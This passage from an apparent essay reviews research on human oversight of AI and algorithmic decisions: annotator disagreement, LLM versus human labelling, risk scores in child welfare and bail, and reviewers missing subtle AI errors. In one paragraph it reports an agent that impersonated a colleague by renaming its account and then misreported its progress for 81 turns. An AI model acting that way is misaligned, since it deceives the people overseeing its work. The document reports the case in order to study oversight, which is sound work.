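Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual judgments behind two such datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Leaving out cases where the annotators had only slight preferences or called a tie, the researchers found diverging preferences in 39 percent of MultiPref and 24 percent of HelpSteer2, or just over 30 percent of the two combined. In 11 percent of MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one response while others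 strongly preferred the other.

To find out why, the researchers read samples of the divided pairs and assigned causes, often more than one per pair. Length was the most common cause, at 38 percent in MultiPref and 44 percent in HelpSteer2. About a fifth of the divided pairs involved a request with two reasonable interpretations. For example, a request to pretend to be a database server got one response in which the chatbot described itself as a server and another that imitated a server's command prompt. Other causes were formatting, taste in creative writing, and disagreement over whether the chatbot should have refused.

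In *Position*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) cite this work as showing that fewer than 25 percent of the disagreements are pure annotation error. The evidence for that figure is weaker than it sounds. Zhang and colleagues reported that factors such as length, complexity and unclear requests influenced over 75 percent of disagreements, and Xu and colleagues treat the remainder as an upper limit on error. But an annotator can be careless about a pair that also differs in length, so error may affect more than the remainder. The study's "errors" category, which accounts for 14 percent of divided pairs in one dataset and 24 percent in the other, covers mistakes in the AI responses, not annotators' slips. Zhang and colleagues also relied on their own interpretations to identify the causes, and they agreed only moderately. It seems safe to conclude that carelessness does not explain most of the disagreement,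 but how much it does explain remains unknown.

### When models and people label the same texts

Even if people disagree on ambiguous items, they might still handle them better than machines do. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, by Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), tests this directly. The researchers took 14 published political science studies, picked one yes-or-no question from each, such as whether a text contains negative campaigning, and drew 100 texts at random per study. Thirteen large language models (LLMs, the kind of system behind chatbots), released between May 2024 and April 2026, and three human coders working separately answered the questions. They all used the same written codebook, a set of definitions and rules for applying the labels. The researchers also recruited 165 online workers, who each labelled 20 texts from one study.

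Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no more than chance would produce. Among the three human coders, all doctoral students with the same instructions, it ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotional rhetoric, where they agreed no better than chance.

| Average agreement (alpha) | Seven studies where people agreed more | Seven studies where people agreed less |
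|---|---|---|
| Between human coders | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Between models and human coders, all models but the oldest | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

Models therefore agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, and online workers did worse than the models. To see whether the same texts were hard for both models and people, Nakamura and colleagues set aside one coder at a time and sorted the texts by whether the other two agreed. In the more reliable studies, the models matched the coder who was set aside on 89 percent of texts where the other two agreed and 66 percent where they did not. In the less reliable studies, the figures were 81 and 65 percent.

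The models disagreed with people much more often on texts that divide people. But those texts are a minority, and the study's averages imply that more than half of all disagreements between models and coders still occurred on texts where the other two coders agreed. In some of those cases the remaining coder disagreed with the other two, and in others the model may have been wrong.

The comparison calls for caution because the three coders were the researchers themselves and had no training or practice round, so a trained team would probably have agreed more. GPT-5.5, one of the 13 language models tested, also helped draft the codebooks, which might have made the instructions easier for models to follow. However, the main findings held for three studies with original, more detailed codebooks. Earlier evidence is mixed, and Nakamura and colleagues cite work by Halterman and Keith in which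 models struggled to apply political scientists' specialised definitions. Agreement also doesn't measure accuracy, as the 60–40 example shows. Two annotators can find the same texts hard even though one is right more often, and detecting that difference requires an answer key.

Even so, the study weakens the argument that people resolve ambiguity, which holds only if people can handle cases that are hard for machines. On these tasks, many of the texts that were hard for machines were also hard for people, and a reviewer who overrode the machine on such a text would often replace one defensible label with another.

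### What is left of the human advantage

People made one large improvement in the study by changing the rules rather than individual labels. One question asked whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics, and the coders' agreement on it was only 0.27. The researchers rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions, explicit rules on what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. The coders' agreement rose to 0.64, and several recent models agreed with the human coders at between 0.54 and 0.64. Two of the weaker models got worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were harder for them to apply.

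Annotators can agree more without labelling better. Aroyo and Welty describe another project's guidelines, which treated a person's location as permanent. Annotators who followed them had to record Monica Lewinsky as being in Washington based on a sentence about her getting away from it, so they would all agree on the wrong answer. Someone who knows what the labels are for still has to judge whether a rule captures what it is supposed to.

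Disagreement between models can help identify the cases on which people disagree. Nakamura and colleagues compared the 13 models with one another and found that two randomly chosen models gave different labels about 8 percent of the time on texts where the human coders were unanimous, and about 25 percent of the time on texts where the coders split. An organisation could use these disagreements to send doubtful cases to people and, better still, to find out which of its rules are unclear. Such disagreements are more informative than the confidence of a single reviewer, who may not realise that others would label the case differently.

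People may also remain a better source of evidence than models about what people think. A model can give the most common answer and still be wrong about how many people would give another. In *Rethinking Ground Truth*, Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025) compared models with human labels on 300 TikTok posts about a German state election. The best models did very well at judging whether a post was political, which people largely agreed on. People often disagreed about whether a post was intolerant, and for this question the researchers compared the share of people who said yes with the probability that the model gave. The largest model in one family was much further off than the medium-sized one, while in another family the largest did best on four of six measures across the contested questions. Riedler and colleagues found that the uncertainty of 13 models that process both images and text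 only weakly tracked that of people. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that similar research on language models found they partly match patterns of human disagreement. The models that Ruiz and Riedler tested were fairly small or are now old, so the gap may be narrower for the strongest current systems.

### Telling a different reading from a mistake

An organisation that finds its reviewers disagreeing needs to know whether to retrain them or to accept that the case has more than one answer. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a statistical model for separating the two. It borrows from survey research, which has long treated an answer as a true value plus error. When annotator *i* labels item *j* on occasion *t*, the label depends on five things:

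label = f(μ_j + δ_ij, β_j, ρ_i, σ_ijt)

- μ_j is the reading of the item that people share.
- δ_ij is the difference between that shared reading and this annotator's own considered reading.
- β_j is how difficult the item is for everybody.
- ρ_i is the annotator's lasting tendency, such as a habit of missing sarcasm.
- σ_ijt is a passing lapse, for instance from tiredness.

The function f turns these into the probability of each possible label. Suppose that two annotators judge whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive. If one always says yes and the other always says no, and both stand by their answers on reflection, the difference lies in δ. If both regard sarcasm as offensive but one keeps failing to notice it, the difference lies in ρ. If one clicks the wrong button by accident, it lies in σ. The traditional model has no δ, so it counts every departure from the shared answer as error.

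One label from each person is not enough to separate these causes. Chew and colleagues therefore used a dataset in which four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs and explained each choice. Two months later, the same four judged all the labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. If an annotator rejected their own earlier answer, they had probably made a mistake. If they accepted it but a colleague rejected it, they may have read the sentences differently.

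Under the model, if differences between items account for nearly all the variation in these later judgments, people are trying to measure one shared truth and some items are just hard. If most of the variation lies between annotators, and between particular pairs who regularly accept or reject each other's reasoning, several stable readings exist. The variance was 0.94 for items, 1.16 for the annotators as judges, 0.23 for particular pairs and 0.02 for the annotators whose labels were being judged. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the task better, but the results look more mixed. Items mattered almost as much as judges, and a judge who accepts fewer answers may be strict rather than committed to a different reading. With only four annotators, one unusually strict person could account for much of the result.

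The odds that an annotator departed from the consensus were about nine times as high on ambiguous items, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the researchers identified ambiguous items from patterns in the same labels. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, warn of similar circular reasoning, in which people infer that a task is subjective because annotators disagree, and then attribute the disagreement to the task's subjectivity. Avoiding this requires evidence beyond the labels, such as a later outcome or a reason that the annotator can defend. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that even a stable reading can be wrong, since two people may agree consistently only because they share a bad shortcut.

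### Majority labels, distributions and chosen panels

The most common way to combine several annotators' answers is to keep the majority's. This is sensible when one answer is right and annotators make mistakes independently of each other. On contested items it hides the disagreement, because ten annotators who split six to four produce the same label as ten who agree. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained on such labels favoured one response about as strongly when people were divided as when they agreed, and that training on every individual label did not fix this. If the same 40 percent of people are outvoted on each of 100 items, the majority labels reflect their view on none of them.

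Keeping the distribution avoids this. The label becomes "60 percent offensive" instead of "offensive". Gruber and colleagues describe a more detailed label that gives each possible percentage a probability, which also shows how uncertain the 60 percent is. Six people out of ten are much weaker evidence for that figure than 600 out of 1,000. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict a spread of scores instead of a single score. These models were better than standard ones at telling pairs people disagreed on from pairs they agreed on, with an AUC 0.16 higher.

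Distributions are also useful for statistics. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range that covers every way of classifying the ambiguous items. If 300 of 1,000 texts are clearly negative, 550 are clearly not and 150 are ambiguous, the share of negative texts is between 30 and 45 percent. Majority voting would produce a single number in that range and hide how much it depended on contestable choices.

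But a reviewer usually has to decide. The hiring manager must either invite the applicant or not, even if 60 percent of the people asked would invite them. A distribution of answers can show that a case deserves a second opinion or a clearer rule, but not which decision is right. It also describes only the people who were asked. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 80 percent of one and 20 percent of the other consider a comment offensive. Opinion in the whole population is evenly divided. If nine in ten annotators come from the first group, however, 74 percent of annotators will call the comment offensive. Hiring more annotators in the same way will make that figure more precise, but it won't bring it closer to 50 percent.

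For this reason, Xu and colleagues recommend choosing annotators as a survey firm chooses respondents, by deciding whose views the labels should represent, setting quotas for different groups, and adjusting the weights afterwards if some groups are still underrepresented. Where a single decision is unavoidable, they suggest doing as courts do, which is to issue one binding ruling by majority but publish the dissenting opinions. These proposals come from a position paper and are untested. A panel chosen this way would still split on a 60–40 case, but the 60 percent would represent the view of most people in a deliberately chosen population.

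The right way to handle disagreement therefore depends on the kind of ambiguity. A majority vote is reasonable for an unclear scan if the disease is either there or not. If a category is vague, it is better to clarify the rule first, then record the distribution of labels if doubt remains. When people disagree because their values differ, who is on the panel may matter more than how their votes are counted.

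### When it matters whose judgment it is

Xu and colleagues argue that developers should preserve human label variation as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*) because it embodies the plurality of human values. Their argument concerns training data, but similar reasoning could answer much of the evidence above. On a question of value, a person's judgment may matter because of whose it is, not because it is more accurate. A jury's verdict counts because the law gives the decision to the jury, and software that could predict every verdict would not gain the right to deliver one. On this view, the case for human judgment does not require people's answers to be better than the machine's, and disagreement among people does not weaken it, since we should expect people with different values to disagree.

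This is a serious reply, but it justifies fewer reviewers than it might seem to. It doesn't apply when the question is whether a scan shows a bleed or what a sentence about typhus says. It also doesn't justify giving the decision to whichever employee is on shift. A content moderator hired by a contractor to clear a queue has no special claim to decide what a community should tolerate, especially if four in ten colleagues would decide differently. The reply supports only reviewers with standing, meaning a person whom those affected have chosen, an official who must answer to them, or a panel that represents them. Like the appeals to dignity and accountability that Crootof and colleagues distinguish from error correction, it can justify giving a person the decision, but an organisation can't use it to promise that the decisions will contain fewer mistakes.

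## What reviewers know that the data leave out

A stronger argument for human review is that the reviewer may know something about the case that the software never received. A hiring manager who phones an applicant's last employer gets new evidence, whereas rereading the transcript that the software scored produces only a second opinion. The new evidence can correct the score even if the manager is generally a worse judge of applicants than the software.

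*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) points out that an expert may have information that is missing from the data, apply a different rule to the same data, or both. The two look the same from the outside, because in both cases the reviewer disagrees with the machine. The difference matters because a better model can make a second opinion on the same data unnecessary, but it can't make up for missing information.

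### A test for outside information

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, propose a way to tell the two apart. Let X be the data the algorithm receives, Y the outcome and Ŷ the expert's prediction. If the expert adds nothing that an algorithm could not get from X, then among cases with the same X the expert's predictions are unrelated to the outcomes:

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

To test whether a doctor uses information that the data leave out, researchers pair up patients whose recorded data are nearly identical, swap the doctor's decisions at random within each pair, and check how often the swapped decisions do as well as the real ones. If they rarely do, the doctor was telling apart patients who look alike in the data.

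In an invented example, a doctor sees 100 pairs of patients. In each pair, the doctor admits one patient and sends the other home, and only one of the two turns out to need a hospital bed. A doctor with no outside information would admit the right patient in about 50 pairs, and would have less than a 1 in 500 chance of doing so in 65 or more.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. A standard risk score with nine inputs was arguably more accurate than the doctors, but the doctors' decisions contained information that the score lacked, which a comparison of accuracy alone would not have shown.

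Passing the test shows that the doctors have something to contribute, but not that their overrides improve results. "Outside" here means only outside the score's nine inputs, so a fact in the patient's hospital record counts if the score doesn't use it. A later paper, *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024), uses human judgment to separate cases that look the same to an algorithm. Although algorithms often beat people on average, human judgment improved predictions on some cases, which the method could identify in advance.

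### A faulty score at a child-welfare hotline

The best-known field evidence comes from an accident involving a risk score that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced at its child-welfare hotline in August 2016. Call workers there decide whether to send an investigator to a family. They know what the caller said, and they can look up hundreds of items about the family in the county's records. The tool used those records to score each child from 1 to 20 on the risk of removal from the home and on the risk of another call to the hotline, and it displayed the highest score in the case. If any child's removal score reached 18, the tool labeled the case "mandatory", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

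It later emerged that database queries had been wrongly returning zeros for some inputs, so a family with a long history could look as if it had none. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were much too low and others too high.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the score that each call should have had. They could then compare calls with the same displayed score but different correct scores, a comparison that nobody could ethically have set up on purpose. Workers who followed the display blindly would have investigated such calls equally often. The data covered 11,802 calls, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate and those about families with an open investigation.

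| Cases | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11–15, lower than it should have been | almost 60% |
| Other cases with a displayed score of 11–15 | around 30% |
| All cases displayed as mandatory | 66% |
| Cases wrongly displayed as mandatory | 57% |

The workers were good at catching scores that were too low. Among cases that should have carried the mandatory label, they investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

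The reviewers did less well with scores that were too high, where a difference appeared only at the top of the scale. They overrode 43 percent of the wrong mandatory labels, but also 34 percent of the mandatory labels overall. Not all of the other overrides were mistakes, since a family the county has just investigated may not need another visit.

A worker who never looked at the screen would also have more often investigated families whose scores were too low, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that anyone recognised a score as wrong. But the workers did not ignore the tool. After it was introduced, they investigated 71 percent of the cases that met the mandatory threshold, up from 58 percent, while the overall rate stayed at around 45 percent. They seem to have used the scores without depending on them.

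The study has no record of what happened to children whose families the workers decided not to investigate, and the correct score is only a prediction. For investigated families, the data also include the investigator's decision on whether the county should provide services. Among those with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the decision was yes for more than half of the underscored families and 15 percent of the rest. This supports the call workers' choices, but it is a colleague's judgment and covers only the families who were investigated.

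De-Arteaga and colleagues also could not see which information changed a worker's mind. It may have been information from the call, which the model never received. But the workers could also open the county's records and read the correct figures behind the wrong score, in which case they were using data the model was supposed to have. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider access to these records a key reason for the result, along with the workers' experience of making these decisions before the tool existed. They leave open whether people hired later would do as well.

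### A tool that never hears the allegation

A later trial, covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county, deliberately kept the two kinds of information separate. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. A tool predicted each child's risk of removal from the home, mainly from the family's past contact with child protection, without using the current allegation. The team heard the allegation read aloud and then, for randomly chosen families, could look at the score.

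Grimon and Mills (2025) report in *Better Together?* that access to the score reduced later hospital admissions for injury by 21 percent, from about 0.17 to 0.13 per child. That estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07), but a broader index of harm to children also fell (p = 0.046). The teams chose different families to investigate, but did not investigate more families overall or more of those with high scores.

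Their overrides seem to have been mostly sound. Some children had the highest possible score, but the team decided not to investigate. These children later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams couldn't see the score, compared with only 0.1 when they could. This result too is on the edge of statistical significance.

Grimon and Mills conclude that teams using the tool do better than either the teams or the tool alone. The evidence is much firmer for the comparison with the teams alone. Legal constraints ruled out letting the tool decide, so the researchers simulated investigating the 30 percent of children with the highest scores, using assumptions that favoured the tool. Teams using the tool did slightly better at preventing harm than this simulation, but the difference was within the margin of error.

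### Most judges do worse when they override

Bail judges also have information that their algorithms lack, but most of the judges in one American city used it badly. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city. The law there allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. An algorithm estimated this risk and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12 percent of its recommendations to release and 54 percent of its recommendations to detain.

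A lenient judge will see more misconduct than an equally skilled strict one, so Angelova and colleagues evaluated overrides by comparing each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For example, a judge who releases 80 percent of defendants is compared with a rule that releases the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores.

Misconduct can be observed only among defendants who were released. Some defendants whom the algorithm would have released were in jail, so nobody knows what they would have done outside. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. They can't assume that the jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score, because the judge may have detained them for a good reason that the data don't show.

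Angelova and colleagues got around this by using the way the court assigns cases. Defendants arrested at the same time and place are assigned a judge effectively at random, so the judges face similar groups of people. Among defendants below a certain risk score, some judges release 80 percent, some 90 percent and some nearly all. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the release rate and extended the line to 100 percent to estimate the misconduct rate if every one of these defendants went free. Repeating this at different scores shows how the algorithm would have done at each release rate. The method assumes that the trend continues up to 100 percent, but the extension is usually short because many judges release almost everyone with a low score.

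By this measure, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better. An estimated 69 percent (standard error 14 percentage points) did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. Misconduct was on average 2.4 points higher than under the algorithm.

The better judges did not override less often, and they used the recorded facts in much the same way as the other judges. Experience, political party and a law degree made no significant difference, though former police officers were less likely to be in the better group. Angelova and colleagues then trained a model to imitate each group's decisions from the recorded data alone. The two models performed almost identically, but the better judges did better than their model and the weaker judges did worse than theirs. This suggests that the groups differed in how they used information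 outside the recorded data.

The weaker judges were less likely to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, which are weak predictors of misconduct. They were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, which is a stronger predictor. They also reacted to irrelevant events. After a hearing involving another defendant's arrest for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed.

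This explanation of how the groups differ is less certain than the main result. Estimates for individual judges were noisy, so the "better" group included every judge with less than a 90 percent estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm.

Results from other courts are mixed. *Man and Machine*, a review of AI and judicial decisions by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), cites a study by Ben-Michael and colleagues in which a widely used risk score made more classification errors than judges did without it. The first randomised field trial of such a score found no significant change in judges' error rates, although they followed its recommendations 70 percent of the time. According to Grimon and Mills, that trial evaluated only one judge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on court decisions, and that evidence on when overrides help is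 still limited. The 90 percent figure comes from only one city and one algorithm, but it shows that extra information doesn't guarantee a better decision.

### Relevance, weight and time

Extra information can help only if it bears on the outcome. An allegation of abuse clearly bears on whether a child is in danger, while an out-of-state address turned out to be a poor predictor of misconduct. The distinction is often harder to make in court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give a defendant's remorse as an example of useful information that an algorithm can't observe, and demeanour as an example of noise, but a judge would struggle to tell the two apart.

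Reviewers also have to give the information the right weight, which is easier when they know what the machine has already taken into account. The Colorado workers knew that the score summarised family history and left out the allegation, so they could concentrate on what was missing. This put them at less risk of making the radiologists' mistake of counting the same evidence twice. Putting more pressure on reviewers does not replace this knowledge. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges followed advice to detain much more often just before a competitive election, but misconduct changed little.

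Finally, finding and using outside information takes time. The bail judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant nothing. The Colorado teams spent at least 15 minutes on about a quarter of their cases, and the tool helped mostly in these and other complex cases. The extra time may not be the reason, since the teams probably talked longest about the hardest families. And the better bail judges had the same short hearings as the others.

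Pennsylvania's sentencing tool displays the words "Additional Information" when a defendant's estimated risk is low or high, to prompt the judge to order a report on the person's background. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 15 judges and found that they overwhelmingly ignored the tool. She attributes this to county habits about ordering reports, changes that had weakened the tool, and poor communication with judges. The state had also given probation departments no extra resources for the reports. A judge who ignores the tool in this way is exercising discretion, but has no new information to justify it.

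### Once the model can read the file

Much of the outside information in these studies was already in writing. The bail judges found most of theirs in a report that described the charges and noted whether the defendant was homeless or might threaten a witness. The Colorado tool lacked the allegation because the text never reached the state servers that ran the tool. Older scoring tools need their inputs arranged in columns, but a language model can read reports and call notes. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving algorithms the information that the best judges use.

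This would probably remove much of the reviewer's advantage. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) explains that the value of combining two sources depends on how much information each has that the other lacks, so it shrinks as their information overlaps. Little of that value may be left. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found that people were right and the AI was wrong on only 8.9 percent of items, and that the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which items those were. Combining the two sets of judgments raised accuracy from 68.9 to 69.3 percent.

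Grimon and Mills prefer to keep some information out of the tool so that people have a clear area of expertise of their own. This may be sensible where the law requires a person to decide and a narrow tool predicts well enough. But their trial did not compare a narrow tool with a broad one, and they accept that an algorithm with richer data could in principle outperform the teams. If it did, withholding useful facts from the model to keep its reviewers useful would leave more children at risk.

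Reviewers' ability to gather new information is likely to be a longer-lasting advantage. A reviewer with the time and authority can ring the caller back, or ask a patient about a symptom that nobody wrote down, and add the answer to the file. Software can ask questions too, as MAI-DxO does in its simulated cases, but it can't yet visit a family at home.

The Allegheny fault suggests another reason to keep a reviewer, even if the model is entitled to see everything. The call workers could correct bad scores because they could check the county's records themselves instead of relying on the tool's faulty copy. A model that reads whole case files can also receive damaged or outdated copies. A reviewer has a chance of noticing the fault if they can open the original file, but not if they see only the model's summary.

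## Subtle errors and why reviewers accept them

A reviewer who can open the original file will do so only if something prompts them, and many errors don't. An error is *subtle* if the output looks correct until someone checks it against another source, such as a patient's record, a customer's instructions or the web page a price came from. A crash is not a subtle error, because anyone who runs the program sees it.

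### Wrong details, omissions and unstated assumptions

A wrong detail is a false statement in the output. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, describe errors by AI scribes, which draft doctors' notes from recorded consultations. Two of the three commercial scribes they had audited recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. The doctor who made the call can catch this error by comparing the note with what happened, but a colleague who reads it a month later may have no reason to doubt it.

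An omission is harder to check because there is no sentence to look up. If a patient mentioned an allergy and the note leaves it out, the reviewer has to remember the allergy or go back to the conversation. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of scribe notes in which omissions made up 54 to 86 percent of all errors. Doctors' own notes are incomplete too. When the researchers compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public datasets with their transcripts, every note differed in at least one material way.

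An unstated assumption makes an output right on one reading of the task and wrong on another. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of people using a web agent, software that operates a browser by itself. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Washington state residents have their own prices, and the agent assumed that the family lived elsewhere, so its answer could be correct for a family from another state. Only the user knows where the family lives, and only two of the twelve participants noticed the agent's assumption.

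### A fact about the reviewer

Reviewers may accept an error because it is subtle, but also because of automation bias, the tendency to let a system's output replace their own search for information. The bias takes two forms. Suppose that software sorts recordings of heartbeats into normal and abnormal. If it calls a healthy heart abnormal and the physician agrees despite hearing nothing wrong, the physician has followed a wrong output. If it calls a heart with a murmur normal and the physician therefore listens less carefully and misses the murmur, the physician has overlooked what the software failed to flag. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) quotes Mosier and Skitka's 1996 description of the bias as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information-seeking and processing".

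A missed error does not prove automation bias. A physician might overlook a wrong dose in a colleague's letter as easily as in an AI draft, or might not have the record that would expose it. Counting how many planted errors reviewers catch therefore shows how much protection the review gives, but finding out why they miss the rest requires a comparison with people who work unaided.

### Drafted replies to patients

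Some health systems use AI to draft doctors' replies to patients' online messages. Biro and colleagues (2025) planted factual mistakes and harmful omissions in such drafts and had primary care physicians review them. The physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's summary in *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, so their c in the error formula would be about one third. Epocrates reports that between 13 and 15 participants failed to deal adequately with the errors, which suggests a group of only about 20.

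Fox and colleagues note that the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. Language models doing the same kind of checking were much worse at detecting omissions. Fox and colleagues gave the models a sound clinical note and a copy with one flaw, then measured how reliably they scored the flawed copy lower, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Eight versions of the checker scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered statement, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission. People may therefore be better at noticing missing information, but a reviewer who misses two thirds of the faulty drafts is still a weak safeguard.

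### Thirty-six people and a coding agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded what reviewers did between receiving flawed work and accepting it. Their 36 participants, who all knew at least basic Python, each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, which writes and edits programs on request. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two others it failed an automatic check, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, meaning that it broke one of the written requirements but passed the check. Participants were warned in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

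One task was to total a member's charges by adding approved amounts and subtracting refunds. The defective code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not expose this error. Testing one approved charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. The record of their actions shows where the other attempts stopped.

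| How the case ended | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| The participant ran only the compulsory check | 6 |
| The participant checked in general terms, for instance by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| The participant tested a real risk, but not the one that had gone wrong | 5 |
| A test exposed the defect, but the participant did not recognise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
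| The participant fixed the defect | 28 |

In 65 of the 71 misses, the participant did more than the compulsory check, but the most common reason for failure was that the extra checking had no specific target. Participants usually recognised the defect once a test had exposed it.

Participants usually did not know when they had missed a defect. After 34 of the 43 misses (79 percent), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first three tasks, their average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the silent defect and 4.12 when they had missed it. After the researchers showed them their results, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent in the next three tasks, but their average confidence after a miss was still 3.94.

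People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, provided that each person's ratings were compared only with one another. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the one they fixed. Participants also spent longer on tasks where they fixed the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair.

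Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Success rates ranged from 8 to 75 percent across defects, so a different set of tasks could have produced a quite different average. The overall rate may overstate how well reviewers catch defects, because two tasks in three contained some kind of defect and people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

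Kaufman and Murali (2026) found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy in a larger experiment, reported in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. They showed 86 Python programmers AI-written assertions, which are lines that state what must be true at some point in a program, such as that a balance is never negative. The programmers recognized 74 percent of the correct assertions as correct but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones as incorrect, and they were similarly confident in both cases. Adding plain-language explanations gave no overall benefit.

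### Reading an agent's account of its own work

Many agents display a trace, a list of the steps they took and the reasons for them, so users can look for mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested how well this works in three studies with Magentic-UI, a web agent that shows such a trace. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study's aquarium task, ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer, even though participants could watch the agent, question it and take over the browser. In six attempts the agent could not find the youth price and made an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the correct total. The trace was so long and repetitive that several people looked only at the final answer.

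The second study replaced the long trace with summaries and asked participants to judge whether finished answers were correct. They identified 39 percent of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 percent when shown a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the two formats were used with different tasks. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote in their explanations that the process looked "reasonable". An agent can follow a sensible plan but misread a page halfway through, and a flowchart shows the plan more clearly than the misreading.

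For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the trace and linked each requirement to the relevant screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the ordinary trace for four and the checklist interface for the rest. Judging from the published averages, they accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. The checklist helped them find errors faster, but it also raised their average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer, from 3.6 out of 7 with the ordinary trace to 4.8.

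One likely reason is that the checklist was based on the agent's own account, so it gave participants no independent source to check against. If the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the checklist showed a green tick. However, a study this small could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy, and participants could redo the task in their own browser, which may have evened out the results.

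The evidence a reviewer needs is often in the trace. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs. The original error typically entered about a fifth of the way through, and in 72 percent of the runs something that contradicted it appeared before the failure. In another run they describe, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some files were. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A user who read only the latest update would have seen nothing odd.

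### Wrong advice for trained physicians

Training in how AI fails might help reviewers catch its errors. Qazi and colleagues tested physicians with such training in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial that ran from June to August 2025. The 44 participants, recruited in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received error-free recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which version each participant had received.

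The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9 percent and the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3 percent, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment (95 percent CI 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases in the error-free group and 76.1 percent in the flawed-advice group. About 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician. Because some physicians never looked at the advice, and half of the flawed-advice group's cases contained no error, the loss among those who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger than 14 points.

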